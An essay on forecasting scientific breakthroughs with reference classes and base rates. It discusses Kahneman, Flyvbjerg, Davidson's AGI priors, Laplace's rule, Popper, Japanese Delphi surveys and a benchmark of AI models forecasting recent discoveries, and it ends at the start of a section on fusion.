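# Reference classes for forecasting breakthroughs in scientific understanding

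## Reference classes, and why discoveries may be harder to forecast than machines

Reference class forecasting uses the record of similar past work to estimate how long new work will take, what it will cost, or whether it will succeed. The past cases form the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, they produced the outcome being forecast. Planners use the method for railways and bridges. Some forecasters have also tried it on scientific breakthroughs, but it is less reliable there because the past cases are fewer and less alike, and historians often disagree about when they happened.

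The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, traces the idea to an embarrassing experience of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write an Israeli high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year of Friday meetings the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the curriculum expert in the group, how long other teams had taken from the same point. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated the present team slightly below average, though his own guess a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as the others. The team carried on and finished eight years later.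 By then the education ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's way of guessing the inside view. It means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, which here were the number of chapters and the time the early ones had taken. Fox's answer about other teams was the outside view, a forecast from similar past cases. The inside view failed partly because the early chapters were the easy ones, and partly because plans don't allow for divorces, illnesses and quarrels with a bureaucracy. Kahneman calls the closeness of the eight years to Fox's range a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and in this case it showed that two years was far too short.

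Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned the outside view into a procedure for construction. The planner picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project in that distribution. Rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% and roads 20.4%, all after inflation, and seventy years of data showed no improvement. Errors caused by poor data would scatter around zero and shrink as methods got better. Because these errors did neither, Flyvbjerg blames optimism and, where projects compete for money, deliberate understatement. Planners can correct for such a steady bias, and in 2004 the British government adopted the method for large transport projects.

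The same paper concedes that choosing a reference class is harder when precedents are scarce, as they are for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Most construction avoids this difficulty because even a city's first tramway has precedents in other cities, but a scientific breakthrough is new to everyone.

### One event, many classes

The reference class problem is that any event belongs to many classes, which have different base rates. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman gives the example of a director's next film, which one could compare with the director's earlier films or with other films of the same genre. He thinks there is no single right answer, and he advises trying several classes, trusting the result if they agree, and thinking harder if they do not.

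Reference classes for breakthroughs tend to disagree. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) looked for base rates that might be relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He used each of four reference classes to estimate, or put a limit on, the chance that the first year of serious effort would have succeeded.

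| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that an established research field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
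| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. The class that Davidson trusts most rests on a list of eleven achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. The list includes only successes, a selection effect that the cautious estimate is meant to allow for. The choice of class matters because the report's method gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 with a starting estimate of 1 in 50, but about half a percent with 1 in 3,000.

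Reference class forecasting assumes that cases which look alike also share the hidden causes of speed and delay. This is reasonable when a planner can compare a new tramway with a few dozen others that differ from it no more than they differ from each other. But when there are only a handful of cases, as different as powered flight and a proof in number theory, the forecast depends mostly on which cases the forecaster chooses to include.

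### When has somebody understood something?

This section distinguishes two kinds of awaited event, engineering milestones and advances in understanding. A device or system reaches an engineering milestone when it performs to a stated standard, such as when a fusion reactor yields more energy than it takes in. An advance in understanding occurs when experts accept an explanation of how or why something works and can use it on new cases.

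A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. For the reactor, the criterion must specify which energy inputs count and how long the machine must run. A measurement then settles the question, and the reactor's supporters and critics will get the same reading.

Newton's account of why the planets move as they do is about as clear an advance in understanding as history offers. Suppose two astronomers in 1680 had bet on the year somebody would explain this motion. Newton published in 1687, but Leibniz and others objected that a force acting across empty space explained nothing, and acceptance on the Continent took decades. In 1915 Einstein replaced the theory with a better one. Yet engineers still plan spaceflights with Newton's version because it is simpler and accurate enough, as the engineer Eric Drexler points out in *Engines of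 Creation* (1986). One could defend settling the bet in 1687, around 1740, or not until 1915.

This difficulty comes from the logical form of the two kinds of claim, which Drexler compares in a passage from his later book *Radical Abundance*, quoted on Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*. A design amounts to the statement that a system exists which does a particular thing, so one working example proves it. A physical theory is a statement about all systems of some kind, so one counterexample can refute it but no number of examples can complete the proof. The criterion for a theory therefore has to depend on whether people accept it. Forecasters can require a two-thirds majority in a survey of specialists, a major prize, or a successful prediction about a new case. These rules are workable, but they measure different things and could easily be met decades apart.

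The difficulty of dating an explanation also affects the historical data. Flyvbjerg's procedure requires finished projects with known opening dates. If nobody can say to within thirty years when scientists came to understand planetary motion, then the reference class for future explanations consists of durations with errors of that size, even if the cases are comparable.

### A base rate from the length of the wait

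A forecaster who knows little more than how long a problem has stayed open can still estimate the probability that it will be solved. The simplest formula for this goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident one should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far.

Treat each year of work on the problem as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and suppose at the outset that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year comes out at 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of failure in that year is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), in the year after it (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Multiply these over *m* years and nearly everything cancels, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is what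 remains:

*P* = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

A problem that has been open for 30 years thus has a chance of 10/41, about 24%, of falling in the next ten.

A problem's hazard rate is the chance that researchers solve it in the next unit of time, given that it is still open. Under Laplace's rule, the yearly hazard rate starts at 1 in 2 and falls to 1 in 32 after thirty years without a solution. It falls because each failure gives the forecaster more reason to think that *p* is small, not because the problem gets harder.

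Davidson applied the rule to AGI, counting 64 years from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of AI research, to 2020. The rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, a figure the report rejects. The rule gives a project that hasn't begun even odds of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for anything ambitious. The results also depend on the arbitrary choice of time unit. The ten-year chance rises to 99% if each trial lasts a month and falls to 83% if each lasts two years.

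The remedy is to let reference classes set the starting point. If the chance of success in the first trial is 1/*N*, the formula becomes

*P* = *m* / (*n* + *m* + *N* − 1)

and Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. With a prior chance of 1 in 100 for the first year, the thirty-year-old problem has 10/139, about 7%, for its next decade. With 1 in 300 it has 3%. A base rate converts directly into a value of *N*: if a quarter of the problems in some class fell within twenty years (an invented figure that Davidson uses for illustration), then 20/(20 + *N* − 1) must equal 1/4, and *N* is 61. Davidson calls forecasts of this type semi-informative priors. They draw on a little knowledge of comparable cases and on nothing about the inner workings of the project.

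The correction also rules out a popular rule of thumb, a form of Laplace's rule, that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Davidson's counterexample is a one-month-old building, which nobody expects to come down next month. For the thirty-year-old problem, Laplace's rule gives even odds of a solution within another 31 years, but setting *N* to 100 extends that to 129 years.

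The general form has two more settings. The first is how much each failure counts. In the formula above, every failed year adds one to the denominator of the hazard rate, but Davidson finds it almost as plausible that it should add two, which would lower the hazard rate after thirty years from 1 in 130 to 1 in 160. The second is the year in which the count begins. AI research has a conventional start date, but the question of how the brain produces consciousness does not, and counting from Descartes gives a very different *n* from counting from the first brain scanners. For AGI, one could argue that people have wanted to automate their work since about 5000 BC, and start the count there. If every year since then counts equally and *N* is 100, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.9% to 0.2%. But most of those seven thousand years saw hardly any technical progress, and when Davidson gives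 the quiet years less weight, the chance rises to between 4% and 5%.

### Counting effort in place of years

Giving quiet years less weight is a step toward an effort clock, which measures a problem's age by the research effort spent on it. Suppose our thirty-year-old problem has received 1,000 researcher-years of work, and a fast-growing field will spend 3,000 more on it in the coming decade. If we count each researcher-year as a trial, Laplace's formula gives a 3,000/4,001 chance of a solution in that decade, or about 75%, compared with 24% when we counted calendar years.

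The jump is large enough to arouse suspicion, and Davidson does reject this version of the clock. It assumes that the four-thousandth researcher-year has the same chance of success as the first, with no diminishing returns, and in a growing field it crowds most of the probability into a short stretch of years. The report prefers to count every 1% increase in cumulative effort as one trial. The reasoning comes from a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology improves at the rate

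d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*·*A*^φ

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers, δ a constant and φ a number below 1. In that model each 1% added to the total of past research raises *A* by roughly the same percentage. If equal percentage gains in *A* have equal chances of containing the breakthrough, so do equal percentage gains in effort.

On this clock, the first 1,000 researcher-years amount to about 694 successive increases of 1%, counting from the first researcher-year. The 3,000 still to come quadruple the total, which takes about 139 more. Laplace's formula then gives 139/834, or about 17%. This is below the calendar's 24% because effort grew faster in percentage terms over the past thirty years than it will over the next ten. The same history and hiring plans yield 75% or 17%, depending only on what one assumes about diminishing returns to research. An effort clock is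 surely better in principle, since a problem won't be solved if nobody works on it. But using one requires an economic assumption about those returns that the calendar does not.

The preferred clock raised the estimate for AGI. Davidson assumed that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, and this raised the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. The final average, which also included trials measured in computing power and some chance that AGI is impossible, was again 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The calculation deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, because it is meant as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at that evidence.

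According to Davidson, such formulas suit research at the frontier of knowledge, where no close precedent exists and nobody knows how hard the task is. They are of little use when forecasters can measure how much of a project is complete, as with the number of transistors on a chip, or when clear signs will precede the result. An engineer can often report that a prototype reaches half the required output, but researchers cannot report having half of an explanation when they don't yet know what form it will take. Forecasters therefore have to rely on the crude formula for advances in understanding, where its inputs, a start date and a class of earlier successes, are also hardest to determine.

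### Popper's argument and its critics

An older objection, if correct, would make forecasting discoveries pointless. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of human history. He was arguing against the belief, which he ascribed to Marxists among others, that history follows laws that let us predict the future. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out his argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences history; no rational method can predict the growth of knowledge; so no rational method can predict history. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Popper defends on logical grounds. Anyone who could state today what scientists will discover in 2050 would already know it, so it would no longer be a discovery of 2050.

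The critics have two replies. The Mises Wire article favors the more abstract one, that Popper's claim is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it, but this leaves open how much of it there will be and what else one can say about it. The article compares Popper's argument to a professor telling a class that they cannot know the answers to the questions whose answers they do not know. The professor is right, but the exam may not contain any such questions. The other reply, which the article mentions and sets aside, is that people can foresee the outline of a development without its details. For example, some people predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set.

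The practical reply is the stronger of the two for forecasting dates, although television is an awkward example because it is a machine. Drexler gives a better one while arguing on Popper's side. When Voyager's cameras were still drawings, scientists could already calculate how sharp the pictures of Saturn's rings would be, but what the pictures showed surprised everyone. Anyone with a flight plan could name the month when we would learn what the rings look like up close, even though no one could predict what we would learn. A base rate allows a similar forecast without a flight plan. Nobody needed to foresee a proof to calculate that about 1 in 170 open conjectures were resolved each year. Popper's logic rules out forecasting what an answer will be, but it doesn't rule out forecasting that one will come by 2050.

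A less famous part of Popper's case is a stronger objection to forecasting discoveries from base rates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he held that astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, and that very few other systems are like that. He also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. A trend may be useful to observe, but it cannot support an unconditional prediction. Every base rate in this field is a trend. The rate for conjectures, for example, describes mathematicians working in a certain way, in certain numbers, with certain tools, and it may not hold if those change.

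Part of the argument from logic also survives, because not knowing the answer makes even its date harder to forecast, in two ways. First, researchers who lack an explanation cannot list the steps needed to reach it, so an inside view has little to work with. Kahneman's team misjudged its speed, but it knew how many chapters remained. The Voyager forecast was easy because an instrument already planned would settle the question, whereas for most deep questions nobody knows which instrument would do so. Second, the resolution criterion has to describe the answer to some extent before anyone has it. Early biologists expected to find a special life-force, and Drexler recalls that biology found elaborate molecular machinery instead. If a forecaster of that period had asked when science would identify the life-force, the question would never have resolved, even though biologists went on to explain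 a great deal of what the force was supposed to do.

### Drexler's exemption for engineering

Drexler accepted Popper's conclusion but limited it to science, writing in 1986 that predicting the content of new scientific knowledge is logically impossible, whereas predicting the details of future technology is "merely difficult". He argued that engineers can manage without exact truths. The designer of a suspension bridge does not need to know the exact stress in a cable or the exact stress that would break it, only that the first is safely below the second. Measurement can establish that inequality, though it could never establish an exact equality. A design with enough margin will even remain sound if the theory behind it is overturned, provided that the new theory gives similar numbers.

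Scientists look for the one correct theory, so when several compete, all but one must be wrong, while engineers accept any design that works. Isegoria's *Science versus Engineering* (2013) quotes this contrast from Drexler's later writing. The contrast also matters for base rates because, other things being equal, a milestone with five possible routes to it should arrive sooner than an explanation for which four of the five lines of research are dead ends.

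Drexler acknowledges that none of this tells engineers when a technology will arrive. People who try to predict the time and cost of new technologies generally fail. The space shuttle was clearly possible, yet forecasts missed its first launch by several years and its cost by billions of dollars. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman foresaw machines that would assemble molecules to order, atom by atom, but he could not foresee when they would be built or what they would cost. When biochemists did learn to synthesize DNA to order, they used chemical tricks instead of such machines. Drexler compares technological progress to a race toward limits set by natural law, with a predictable finish line and an unpredictable pace.

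The economist Robin Hanson made this point against Drexler's forecasts for nanotechnology in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique of Drexler*. He argued that knowing what physical law permits helps very little in predicting how soon anyone will achieve it, since the same physics is compatible with steady growth for a few more centuries or very slow growth for millennia. Drexler replied, in a letter that Overcoming Bias published, that he speaks of potential and could not recall having stated any expectation about timing. That is a fair defense, but it leaves his argument with little to offer someone forecasting dates. The exemption for engineering therefore applies to forecasts of what people will be able to build. The outside view of construction and the long delays of fusion research suggest that engineers need base rates almost as much as scientists do when forecasting how soon they will build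 it.

Drexler's test case is Leonardo da Vinci, who understood geometry and leverage and produced many sound machine designs. Yet ball bearings came into use some three hundred years after he proposed them, and one of his chain drives took almost as long, because nobody could make parts that were hard and precise enough. A forecaster who judged those drawings on their merits would have been right that the machines could work, but off by centuries on when they would be built.

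Leonardo's flying machines could never have worked. Birds proved that flight was possible, so he had good reason to expect that people would eventually fly, but without a science of aerodynamics he could not calculate the forces on a wing or how much power and control an aircraft would need. The timing of a working machine depended on when that science was developed. Before putting an awaited device in the same reference class as bridges and ball bearings, a forecaster therefore has to find out whether the science it depends on already exists.

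## Scored forecasts from Japanese expert surveys and AI models

Besides base rates, forecasters can look at how well experts have predicted what science would achieve and by when. Japan has the longest record of such predictions. Its government has surveyed experts about the next thirty years of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth. According to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, no other country has kept up such a series without a break.

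Each of these is a Delphi survey. Panels of specialists write several hundred short statements, called topics, such as the development of an HIV vaccine, and a larger group of experts estimates when each will come true. The organizers then show everyone the group's answers and ask the same questions again. Some people move toward the majority, and the median answer of the second round becomes the forecast. The first five surveys covered 4,320 topics in total, and each drew between 1,300 and 2,500 responses. The number of topics per survey rose from 644 in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992. In 2024 NISTEP invited people to take part in the twelfth survey, which it said would cover about 836 topics and look ahead to 2055.

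Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round changed the median date on only about a fifth of topics, usually by making it two or three years later. The choice of respondents may matter more, because the surveys also accept people who have only read about a subject. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) concluded in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology* that the fifth survey would have been more reliable with only expert respondents.

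### What the 70% figure counts

While preparing the ninth survey, NISTEP's panels classed each topic from the first five surveys as fully realized, partly realized or not realized by the end of 2009. NISTEP's *The 9th Delphi Survey* (2010) reports that the share of topics at least partly realized was 72%, 69%, 74%, 69% and 69% for the five surveys. Generous scoring contributed to these high shares for forecasts that were up to 38 years old.

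The panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual year because, Yokoo explains, it was sometimes hard to determine when a topic had come true. A service forecast for 1980 that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success. The 70% shows that the experts mostly named things that were achievable within a few decades, but it is not evidence that they got the dates right.

The middle category is also broad. It covers topics with two parts, one of which has happened, and topics worded so loosely that they could be judged either way. Of the scored topics from the 1982 survey, the panels judged 25% fully realized and 49% partly realized. They can't have spent long on each topic, because the twelve panels of about eleven people had an average of 360 old topics each, although they could carry over verdicts from a 2004 assessment.

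Finally, NISTEP scored a topic if its forecast date had passed or the topic had already come true, so a topic with a date still in the future could count as a success but never as a failure. This hardly affects the first three surveys, where the rule excluded only 61 of 2,100 topics, but it inflates the fifth survey's success rate. In life science alone, that survey had 46 topics with dates after 2010. NISTEP counted the 29 that the panels considered at least partly realized and left out the other 17.

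The figures are much lower when only fully realized topics count. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research institute, compared the surveys about twenty years after each one. The share of topics fully realized was 28% for the first survey, then 21%, 20%, 16% and, for the fifth, 10%. To explain the decline, the study points to a shift in topics from inventing things to explaining them or spreading them through society, and notes that assessors find the spread of a technology hard to judge. That shift cannot account for much of the later fall. Between the second survey and the fifth, topics about explanation rose only from 2% to 6% of the total and topics about spread from 25% to 27%, while the share fully realized halved. The study's own data suggest that the disappearance of easy topics is a better explanation.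 Topics that experts expected to be realized fairly soon made up between 24% and 32% of each of the first three surveys, but only 2% of the fifth.

Later surveys scored about the same when partly realized topics are counted as successes. NISTEP researchers reassessed 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys, including 147 from the fifth that the earlier panels had judged unrealized. They searched press releases and news reports for evidence, sent the doubtful cases to the institute's network of experts, and then had experienced forecasters review the verdicts. About 70% of the topics were at least partly realized, according to the institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). The full report is Kurogi and Yokoo (2023).

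### Biology did no worse than energy

Yokoo reports that life science, health care and the environment had relatively high realization rates, while transport and energy had low ones. If explanations always took longer to develop than machines, biology would have lagged behind engineering. The field scores from the 1977 and 1982 surveys, as they stood in 2009, show where the difference comes from.

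| Field | 1977 survey: fully | 1977 survey: partly | 1982 survey: fully | 1982 survey: partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life science | 22% | 52% | 19% | 60% |
| Health and medical care | 18% | 56% | 16% | 64% |
| Energy (in 1982, with mineral and water resources) | 22% | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Transport | 19% | 37% | 20% | 35% |
| Information and communications | 48% | 27% | 51% | 28% |
| All scored topics | 29% | 40% | 25% | 49% |

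Biology leads only if the "partly" columns are counted. On full successes alone, life science tied with energy in the 1977 survey and fell slightly behind it in the 1982 survey. The figures still don't support the simple rule, since two large engineering fields did about as badly as biology and only information technology did clearly better. But they don't show that biology is easy to forecast either.

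The reasons for failure differ by field. In health care, the panels blamed technical problems for more than three-quarters of the unrealized topics. In energy, transport and construction, cost was also a major obstacle. Experts in 1992 expected a working way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste by 2009, and the panels blamed social problems for the lack of one. An efficient type of coal-gas power station did not arrive by 2005, which they blamed on cost. Unlike a scientific explanation, an engineering milestone of this size needs a customer and often a political decision, so its date can slip even when engineers know what to build. The research behind an explanation may still need money, however.

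A topic's field is also a poor guide to whether it concerns understanding or technology. Life science includes making drugs and artificial cells, while an energy survey may include a question about why a plasma is unstable. A better test would use the wording of the topics, because the Japanese surveys describe each one as an elucidation, a development, a practical use or a spread into society. An elucidation is close to an advance in understanding, as the term is used here. Neither of the institute's two summaries gives realization rates for the four types, and the number of elucidations would be small in any case. They made up 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 6% of the topics in the first five surveys, or roughly 150 out of 4,320, so the largest scored record of scientific forecasting consists overwhelmingly of forecasts about technology.

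### How a topic about the brain came true early

Yokoo lists verdicts for only a few forecasts of new explanations. She reports that by the end of 2009, thirteen topics from the 1992 survey had come true more than five years ahead of their forecast dates, though the panels classed all thirteen as partly realized. Nine of them concerned life science or medicine, and four were forecasts that something would be clarified. These four included the link between thought and the activity of neurons, expected in 2018, and the neurobiological basis of human emotion, expected in 2017.

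Yokoo concludes that experts may be too quick to assume that anything in biology must take a long time. The verdicts could equally reflect the wording. Neuroscientists had learned something about thought and neurons by 2009, as they had by 1992, and the topic doesn't specify how much would be enough. A forecast about understanding can hardly fail outright when its criterion is this vague, and when it comes true depends on the assessor.

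The HIV vaccine topic, by contrast, needed no interpretation, because researchers either have a vaccine that works or they don't. In 1992, experts expected one by 2003. There was still none in 2009, and the panels gave technical difficulty as the reason. The two verdicts differ because only the vaccine forecast could be proved wrong, so they don't show that explaining thought is easier than making a vaccine.

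### Metastasis and the receding date

Japanese expert surveys repeatedly moved back the expected date for preventing metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body. In 1977, experts expected practical methods of prevention by 1993. In 1982, when the topic appeared under two fields, the forecasts were 1999 and 2003. They moved to 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and to 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. Respondents to the ninth survey expected a preventive drug by 2023 and its general clinical use by 2032. Throughout this period, as Yokoo notes, scientists were steadily learning how cells turn malignant, but this understanding had not yet produced a preventive treatment.

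A date can recede like this even when the forecasting is good. If an open problem has the same chance of being solved each year, its median remaining wait stays the same until it is solved. The sixteen-year wait forecast in 1977 corresponds to a chance of about 4% a year, which leaves a problem roughly a one in four chance of still being open 33 years later. Yokoo chose metastasis because it had been postponed so often, so this example doesn't show how common such cases are.

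The experts seem to have learned too little from the delay. Under Davidson's formula, derived from Laplace's rule, each year of failure adds one year to the median wait. Someone who estimated 16 years in 1977, and knew only that the problem was still open in 2010, should then have estimated 49 years. The ninth survey's respondents estimated 22 years for general clinical use. Laboratory results from the intervening decades may have given them good reasons for a shorter estimate, but the earlier respondents presumably thought they had good reasons too.

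Predicted dates for engineering goals can also keep getting later. The first survey put a traffic control system for large cities in 1983. Later surveys put similar systems in 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2003, and by 2010 Yokoo still described the goal as unrealized, apart from a partial success for the 1982 version. The topic also changed from measuring and directing traffic to managing the demand for it, so it is hard to say whether these were repeated failures of the same forecast or failures of several different ones.

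### Cloning arrived eighteen years early

The sixth survey asked when researchers would be able to clone livestock from somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body. The experts answered 2015. Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, was almost certainly already alive when they filled in the questionnaire, and researchers announced her shortly afterwards, in February 1997.

Earlier panels had come closer. In 1971 experts expected a technique for breeding identical laboratory animals from somatic cells by 2000. The two topics are not the same, but the older forecast missed the announcement by three years and the newer one by eighteen. Biologists evidently became more pessimistic as they learned more about the obstacles, which researchers then found a way around.

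Yokoo blames the method, because a median discards the minority who expect a breakthrough soon, and a second round encourages that minority to join everyone else. Keeping the full range of answers could have provided a probability. If a tenth of the experts expected cloning within two years (an invented figure), reporting only "2015" left out the most useful part of their answer. But the full range would not have fixed this weakness, because before February 1997 a forecaster could not have told the respondents who were right about cloning from those who were equally optimistic about metastasis.

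### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Most of these difficulties are common to long-range forecasting. Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead to see how much to trust such forecasts, but found that it could learn very little.

Many of the forecasts were too vague. One forecaster predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A forecast from 1980 was for the number of cities with more than a million inhabitants in 2000, and researchers later had to estimate the actual number from sources that covered other years. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been badly overconfident or perfectly calibrated. There was usually no simple method, such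 as extending a trend, to compare the forecasts with. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody had arranged to check the results.

The last complaint doesn't apply to the Japanese surveys, because NISTEP checks its past forecasts, but the others do. The 70% figure would be more informative if we knew how many of the same topics a well-read amateur would have expected to come true, or what share the experts themselves thought certain.

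The review also looked at the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts, which avoided most of these faults. Open Philanthropy found that accuracy had declined toward chance by less than people often suggest when they cite the study to show that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. It also found that hardly any ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005. The forecasts were about elections, economic growth and borders, so their relevance to scientific discoveries is uncertain.

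If forecasters can't define an outcome exactly, they can name the people who will judge it, a method from the review that could help with questions about explanations. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, asked whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named judges would decide, and if they disagreed, three named physicists would vote. This method makes almost any question about understanding resolvable, but forecasters then have to predict how the judges will rule as well as what the science will show.

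### Testing AI models on recent discoveries

Researchers can score an AI model's forecasts without a long wait by asking it about discoveries made after its cutoff, the known date at which its training data stop. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built such a test, CUSP, in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. It covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, mostly papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, along with prominent AI papers and record scores on AI benchmarks. The researchers wrote 17,429 questions of four types about these advances and put them to six models.

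In the first type of question, the model predicts whether an advance will happen by a given date. Some of these questions describe the real result, and others describe a version altered to be false. In the second type, the model chooses which of four mechanisms or methods will make the advance possible. In the third, it proposes its own method, which another AI model grades out of ten. In the last, it predicts the month in which the advance will become public.

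OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism 79% of the time for advances made after its August 2025 cutoff, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49% when predicting whether an advance would happen, about the same as a coin toss and below the 57% that a model would get by always answering no. Its own proposals averaged 5.0 out of ten. They scored better for feasibility than for resemblance to what the scientists actually did, where GPT-5.4's 3.3 was the highest mark of any model. This fits Drexler's point that a technical goal usually has several workable routes, so a model may well describe one of them without predicting which one the researchers will take.

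The 49% is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it looks. One pair of questions concerned drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. In the true version, such a drug would strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without adding certain side effects. In the false version, it would not strengthen the pain relief. GPT-5.4 marked the true version false and the false version true. To get both right, it would have needed to predict the result of a particular experiment, which is close to what Popper said nobody could do. A stronger reason for doubt is that GPT-5.4 scored only 50% on advances from before its cutoff, when the results might already have been in its training data, so the test is probably measuring something besides foresight, such as knowledge of fine detail.

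Wu and colleagues checked whether people could do better. They gave human participants and an older model, GPT-4o, the same background material on 100 advances in AI. The people were right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions and the model on 53%. However, many of the advances had already happened when the people took the test. The researchers told them to skip any they recognized, but that can't exclude everything a person half remembers.

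### Are the models late, or is the sample early?

All six models gave dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and GPT-4o by almost three years. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a systematic bias and warn that someone relying on such models might invest too late in a fast-moving field.

Part of the lateness must come from selection, because CUSP contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 considered many possible advances, each with a constant hazard rate and a median wait of twelve months, and correctly gave August 2026 as the median date for all of them. About a third would arrive by the end of March, after 3.3 months on average. If a test included only that third, the forecaster would appear nearly nine months late. The other two-thirds, which would have balanced the average, would be missing from the test because nobody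 had published them yet.

The example is invented, but GPT-5.4's average forecast was August 2026, so selection alone could account for most of its 9.5-month error. Selection can't explain the differences between models, though. GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 have cutoffs two months apart and answered questions about almost the same advances, yet GPT-4o was 36 months late on average and LLaMA only five. At least some models are therefore too pessimistic or poor at predicting dates. LLaMA's dates were the most accurate of the six models', but its score on mechanisms was the worst, so predicting dates well in this test doesn't seem to require much understanding of the science.

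The researchers also compared the models with a rule that always gives the average date of the advances in the sample. On a scale where 1 means the right month every time, this rule scored 0.86 on GPT-5.4's questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.27. The comparison is unfair because the rule's date is calculated from the answers. The advances after GPT-5.4's cutoff all fall within seven months, so anyone who knew that could pick a date in the middle and never be far off.

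A fair test has to set its questions before the outcomes are known and count the advances that fail to arrive, as the Japanese surveys mostly do. Wu and colleagues have started one, called the Time Capsule. In an early example, they asked when AI agents would reach 83% on a test of computer use, on which the record in April 2026 was 79.6%. Agents reached it in May, earlier than all the models predicted. This suggests that the models really are pessimistic, but the first questions to resolve in any such set will be those where events moved quickly, so the early results will again make forecasts look too late.

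GPT-5.4 has since been superseded, and the other five models are older, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current systems could do. They do suggest that newer models will improve more at proposing specific methods than at matching the real method. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the score for resemblance to the real method rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

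### Predicting topics instead of results

A more modest approach is to predict what scientists will work on. Researchers build a network of concepts from the scientific literature and link two concepts when a paper mentions both. A program learns from earlier versions of the network which unlinked pairs later became linked, then ranks today's unlinked pairs by how likely they are to become linked. The scoring also counts pairs that never become linked, so it avoids CUSP's selection problem.

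But a link only shows that somebody wrote about the two concepts together. A program of this type might correctly predict that papers will soon connect metastasis with a new class of drug, but the link would appear whether or not the drug worked. The program also needs concepts that already have names, so it cannot rank an idea nobody has had yet. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish judging research directions from forecasting advances. For someone estimating when an explanation will arrive, a forecast of topics is most useful as an input to an effort clock, because it indicates where researchers will soon work.

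## Fusion energy

Forecasters have been predicting dates for fusion power for more than seventy years, and almost every date that has passed was too early. Fusion power is an engineering goal, but reaching it depended on a science that barely existed when the forecasts began.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. By 1952 physicists understood the reaction well enough to explode a hydrogen bomb. A power station has to release the energy gradually, from a plasma, which is a gas so hot that the electrons have separated from the nuclei. In the 1950s nobody could reliably predict how a plasma would behave in a magnetic field.

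### Three meanings of success

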